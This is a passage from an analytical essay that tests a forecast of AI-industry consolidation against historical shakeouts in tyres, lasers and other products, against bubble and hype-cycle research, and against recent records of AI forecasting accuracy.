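Someone who has studied three booms and found consolidation in all of them can say with 95% confidence only that it happens in at least 37% of booms. Finding it in six out of six would raise this lower bound to 61%, and finding it in 29 out of 29 would raise it to 90%.

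The six markets in the table where vendors disappeared don't justify even the 61%, because some of the disappearances had the same causes. Vendors of shells and Lisp machines sold to many of the same customers and suffered from the same loss of interest in AI. The crash of 2000 hit both CORBA vendors and telecoms carriers. That leaves perhaps four separate episodes, for which the bound is 47%.

These are also booms that people remember, usually because something dramatic happened. Few people write the history of a market whose suppliers stayed in business. Cusick's sample came from the guest list of one company's seminar. A better method is to choose a set of new products first, then count their makers over time, whatever happened to them.

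### Shakeouts in new industries

In 1982, the economists Michael Gort and Steven Klepper tracked how the number of producers changed over time for 46 products. They counted a company as leaving when it stopped making the product, even if it still made other things. They found that the number of producers typically rose and then fell, while prices dropped and output grew.

*Evolutionary trends of industry variables* (Agarwal, 1998) extended this work to 1991, using a directory of American manufacturers. The number of producers showed a distinct peak for 26 of 33 products, or 79%, with a lower bound of about 64%. The seven exceptions were ball-point pens, combination locks, contact lenses, gas turbines, heat pumps, microfilm readers and video cassette recorders. This is much better evidence for consolidation than a handful of famous booms.

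The evidence is less encouraging about timing. Among the 26 products with a peak, the median time from introduction to peak was 25 years. Electric shavers took five years and outboard motors took 53. If Cusick's forecast must come true by late 2036, ChatGPT will be 14 years old at that deadline. Only five of the 33 products had peaked by that age.

An apparent shakeout can also reverse. Gort and Klepper dated one among heat-pump makers to 1970–1973, but Agarwal, with another 18 years of records, found no peak in the number of makers. The two studies collected their counts separately, so differences in the data may explain part of the disagreement. Even so, the example is a good reason not to conclude too much from a year or two of takeovers among coding-tool companies.

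AI could consolidate faster than earlier products did. Jovanovic and Tse found that shakeouts came sooner where technology improved quickly, measured by how fast the product's price fell. The price of penicillin fell by 57% a year and its shakeout began after seven years, while the price of zippers fell by 4% a year and their shakeout began after 63 years. The relationship was loose, and the main comparison covered only eight products.

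By this measure, AI is an extreme case. The price of matching GPT-4 fell by roughly 97% a year, although the average price customers paid per token hardly changed during 2025. A shakeout among model developers is due very soon if the first price is the one that matters, but may not be due at all if the second is. The OECD's count of developers was still rising more than three years after ChatGPT's launch.

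Jovanovic and Tse suggest that companies tend to leave an industry when their equipment needs replacing, because until then they gain little by abandoning equipment they have already paid for. American airlines that closed had aircraft that were on average almost seven years older than those of airlines that survived. If the same happens in AI, specialist cloud companies will be most likely to leave when the chips they bought during the boom become outdated. Most toolmakers own little equipment, so this explanation is much less useful for predicting when they will leave.

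### Why the tyre makers disappeared

The American tyre industry had one of the sharpest shakeouts. Klepper's *Entry and Entrants in Innovative New Industries* reports that it had 278 producers at its peak in 1922 and later only 43. By 1930 four companies had more than 70% of the market. Cusick likewise expects AI to have far fewer suppliers but no single winner. The number of car makers also fell, from 272 to nine, and by 1930 three companies had more than 80% of sales.

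Gort and Klepper's explanation was that much of the useful knowledge in a new industry lies outside the existing producers, so people with new ideas can start companies and compete. As producers gain experience, their own knowledge matters more. Fewer newcomers then enter, and the less efficient companies have to leave.

Klepper later put more emphasis on size. Suppose an improvement saves $1 per tyre and costs $100,000 to develop. A company that makes a million tyres a year earns this back in just over a month, while one that makes 10,000 needs ten years. The larger company therefore develops more improvements and grows further, until newcomers can no longer compete. As this theory predicts, early entrants did best. About one in ten companies that entered between 1901 and 1911 became leaders, compared with about one in a hundred that entered between 1912 and 1925. Klepper found nearly the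 same proportions for television makers.

*The Life-Cycle of a Competitive Industry* (1994) attributes the tyre shakeout mainly to one invention, the Banbury mixer of 1916, which raised the size a company needed to be efficient. On that account, a shakeout depends on when such an invention arrives, which nobody can predict from an industry's age. Klepper's account implies a more gradual process in which the future leaders are probably already in the market. Web search fits Klepper's account poorly, because Google entered after AltaVista and Lycos and overtook both.

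Both explanations fit developers of large models better than toolmakers. A model developer can spread the cost of research over all its customers, and an expensive new training method could easily drive out smaller developers. A company making a tool for accountants needs much less money, and what it learns about accounting may help it more than size would.

Tyres are also an extreme example. *Technological Extinctions of Industrial Firms* (Klepper and Simons, 1997) studied tyres, cars, televisions and penicillin because all four had sharp shakeouts, so these industries can help explain shakeouts but can't show how common they are. Klepper's broader review, *Industry Life Cycles* (1997), found that many industries followed the usual pattern in their early years but others departed from it significantly.

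Lasers are the exception Klepper discusses most. The number of American laser makers rose for more than thirty years after the industry began in 1961. Different kinds of laser served separate markets, so a company that led in one had little advantage in the others. In the late 1980s a technical advance began to merge some of these markets, and a shakeout started in 1996.

Separate AI tools for lawyers, doctors and programmers could survive side by side for years, as lasers did, unless a general-purpose agent becomes good enough to replace them all. The Census Bureau working paper found that shakeouts were the exception across the American economy. This also suggests caution in applying Agarwal's results to AI, since the 33 products were all manufactured goods and software companies have no factories to enlarge.

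Takeovers can create competitors as well as remove them. Klepper found that companies were more likely to produce spin-offs after being acquired. He attributes spin-offs to employees whose good ideas the company fails to recognise, and new owners tend to bring more disagreement. The founders who have left OpenAI and other laboratories fit this pattern. But in tyres and televisions, hardly any companies entered once the shakeout was well under way, so this source of new companies can disappear.

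### Bubbles and the hype cycle

A bubble in share prices is different from a shakeout. In *Bubbles and Crashes* (2019), Goldfarb and Kirsch compared 88 technologies from a 150-year period. They included technologies that never had a bubble, so their sample wasn't limited to memorable booms. They found that four things made a bubble more likely: great uncertainty about how the technology would make money, inexperienced investors, publicly traded companies that specialised in the technology, and a good story about the future.

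AI now has all four. Until Anthropic floated in November 2026, the public could buy shares in chip makers and cloud companies but not in a leading independent model developer. AI therefore looks like a technology that would produce a bubble. But nearly half of the dot-coms in the researchers' earlier study outlived the dot-com bubble, so a bubble would not reliably indicate how many suppliers will remain.

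Gartner, the research firm that also reviewed the application-server vendors, has sold a more general forecast, the hype cycle, since the 1990s. It is a curve of expectations over time that rises from an "innovation trigger" to a "peak of inflated expectations", falls into a "trough of disillusionment", and then climbs a "slope of enlightenment" to a "plateau of productivity". Gartner tells clients that the method gives them a view of how a technology "will evolve over time".

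Two studies that tested Gartner's hype cycle curve found problems with it. Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner´s hype cycle approach*, followed 46 energy technologies through Gartner's reports from 2003 to 2009. For three of them (tidal power, solar panels and a cleaner way of generating electricity from coal), they compared Gartner's account with the number of news articles and online searches. They strongly criticised the method and urged Gartner to base it on a mathematical model, so that it could measure a technology's position on the curve. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for the pattern in Gartner's technology databases and also found inconsistencies.

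The Economist estimated from a rough count in August 2024 that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies went through the whole sequence of excitement, disappointment and wide adoption. Many others became common without a slump. Of those that slumped, about six in ten never recovered.

The hype cycle is therefore a poor way to forecast a technology's future. It is easy to fit to a successful technology afterwards, because most inventions attract some excitement and some disappointment, and the curve has no fixed scale for either. An investor who bought AI shares in November 2026 in the belief that a trough always leads to a plateau would be relying on a pattern that usually doesn't hold. The curve also doesn't track the number of vendors, so even a perfect fit wouldn't test Cusick's forecast.

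### Three ways a boom can end

Senator replaces the single curve with three possible endings. In "disillusionment", the technology fails to meet inflated expectations, funding dries up, companies shut down their pilot projects, and researchers avoid the term AI when they apply for money. In "realism", the boom deflates slowly as people learn what the technology can and can't do, and it becomes one component of larger systems. It reaches Gartner's plateau without falling into the trough. In an "explosion", the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world, as Senator says the internet did.

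A fall in share prices doesn't show which of these endings a boom will have, because an explosion and a disillusionment can look much the same in the months after a crash. Technology shares collapsed after March 2000, yet the internet is the example of a boom that the technology eventually justified.

Customers' behaviour after investors become less generous is more informative. If AI is heading for disillusionment, companies will cancel AI projects and let subscriptions lapse even as prices fall. If it is heading for realism, they will keep using AI but increasingly get it as part of databases, office software and other products, and spending on separate AI tools will level off. An explosion would require revenue to catch up with investment through sales growth rather than a halt in data centre construction.

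These observations will take time. One good year was enough to mislead Cutter Information Corp. about the end of the second AI winter.

The endings can also overlap. Senator classes expert systems as a disillusionment, but he describes how rule processing became an ordinary part of Oracle's databases, which is very close to his definition of realism. The companies and the technique had different endings. The companies matter more for Cusick's forecast, and each ending would affect them differently. Disillusionment would probably reduce the number of suppliers because customers stopped buying, as with Lisp machines, rather than through a shakeout in a growing market. Realism would favour large software companies that can add AI to products they already sell. An explosion would leave room for many more suppliers, but one could still become dominant, since the internet also produced Google.

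### Making better use of analogies

There is some evidence on how to make good comparisons between AI and earlier booms. In *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) asked experts to predict the decisions people had made in eight real conflicts, such as disputes between companies or governments. Experts who simply gave their opinion were right 32% of the time, barely better than the 28% expected from guessing.

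Other experts each listed past situations similar to the conflict, rated their similarity, and noted which possible outcome each one matched. An administrator then used a fixed rule to derive the forecast, so the experts could not adjust it to suit their expectations. These forecasts were right 46% of the time. Accuracy rose to 60% among experts who had thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the one they considered closest.

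Cusick has direct experience from working at AT&T in the 1990s, but bases the forecast mainly on one analogy. The closest precedents for today's AI tools are probably shells, application servers and frameworks, since all three were software for building other software. The number of vendors clearly fell in two of those markets, and two settled on a common standard within ten years. None had a dominant seller. These analogies support the claim about winners somewhat more strongly than the other two claims.

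The experiment is encouraging but limited. Predicting which of a few decisions a government made is very different from predicting the shape of an industry ten years ahead, and even the best group was wrong 40% of the time. The procedure also can't correct for biased memory. An expert who remembers only the booms that ended in takeovers will list only those, and the fixed rule will carry that bias into the forecast.

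### Whether AI is too fast or too general for precedent

A more basic objection is that AI is developing too quickly for any earlier boom to be a useful guide. The best evidence for this is Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which compares 18 months of forecasts with what had happened by October 2026. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting political events, underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it. Only the leaders of AI companies mostly overestimated it, and only slightly.

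Some forecasts greatly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast from more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a mathematics problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, which its AI agents had found. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

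Revenue grew faster than expected too. Superforecasters thought that OpenAI and Anthropic would together have annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. *AI 2027*, a scenario of unusually rapid progress, had the largest AI company bringing in revenue of $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic was bringing in about $65 billion.

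Forecasts over shorter periods were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, against an actual score of 40.7%. Forecasters underestimated the score on a test of cybersecurity skills by 20 percentage points but were fairly close on most of the other tests. Todd says he made his early errors because progress had sped up in 2024 and he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. A forecaster who relied on the pace of the 1990s would have made a much larger mistake of the same kind.

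However, these forecasts were about what AI can do and how much money it earns, not the number of suppliers, their market shares or their use of common standards. The effect of rapid growth on consolidation is also unclear. It might bring the shakeout forward, as Jovanovic and Tse's results suggest, or delay it by leaving room for more companies.

The parts of the economy that decide market structure may also change more slowly than AI models do. According to Todd, most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now. Customers still have contracts to finish and staff to train, and courts take years over competition cases. The appeals in the Google search case were still under way two years after the judge's ruling. In the record of AI promises with deadlines, companies and others met only about one in ten on time, which is another reason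 not to assume that everything connected with AI happens early.

AI's speed has made a visible difference to the forecast for standards. The Model Context Protocol became common among the leading suppliers in less than two years, while developers took about seven to settle on PyTorch as a framework. The earlier cases correctly suggested that a common standard could emerge, but a date predicted from them would have been several years too late.

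AI's generality is a weaker objection, because electricity also spread to almost every industry and its suppliers still consolidated and adopted common standards. None of the products in the earlier cases, such as rule engines and application servers, helped to design their successors. Those cases therefore offer little help in judging whether a laboratory that automates its own research could get far enough ahead to take the market.
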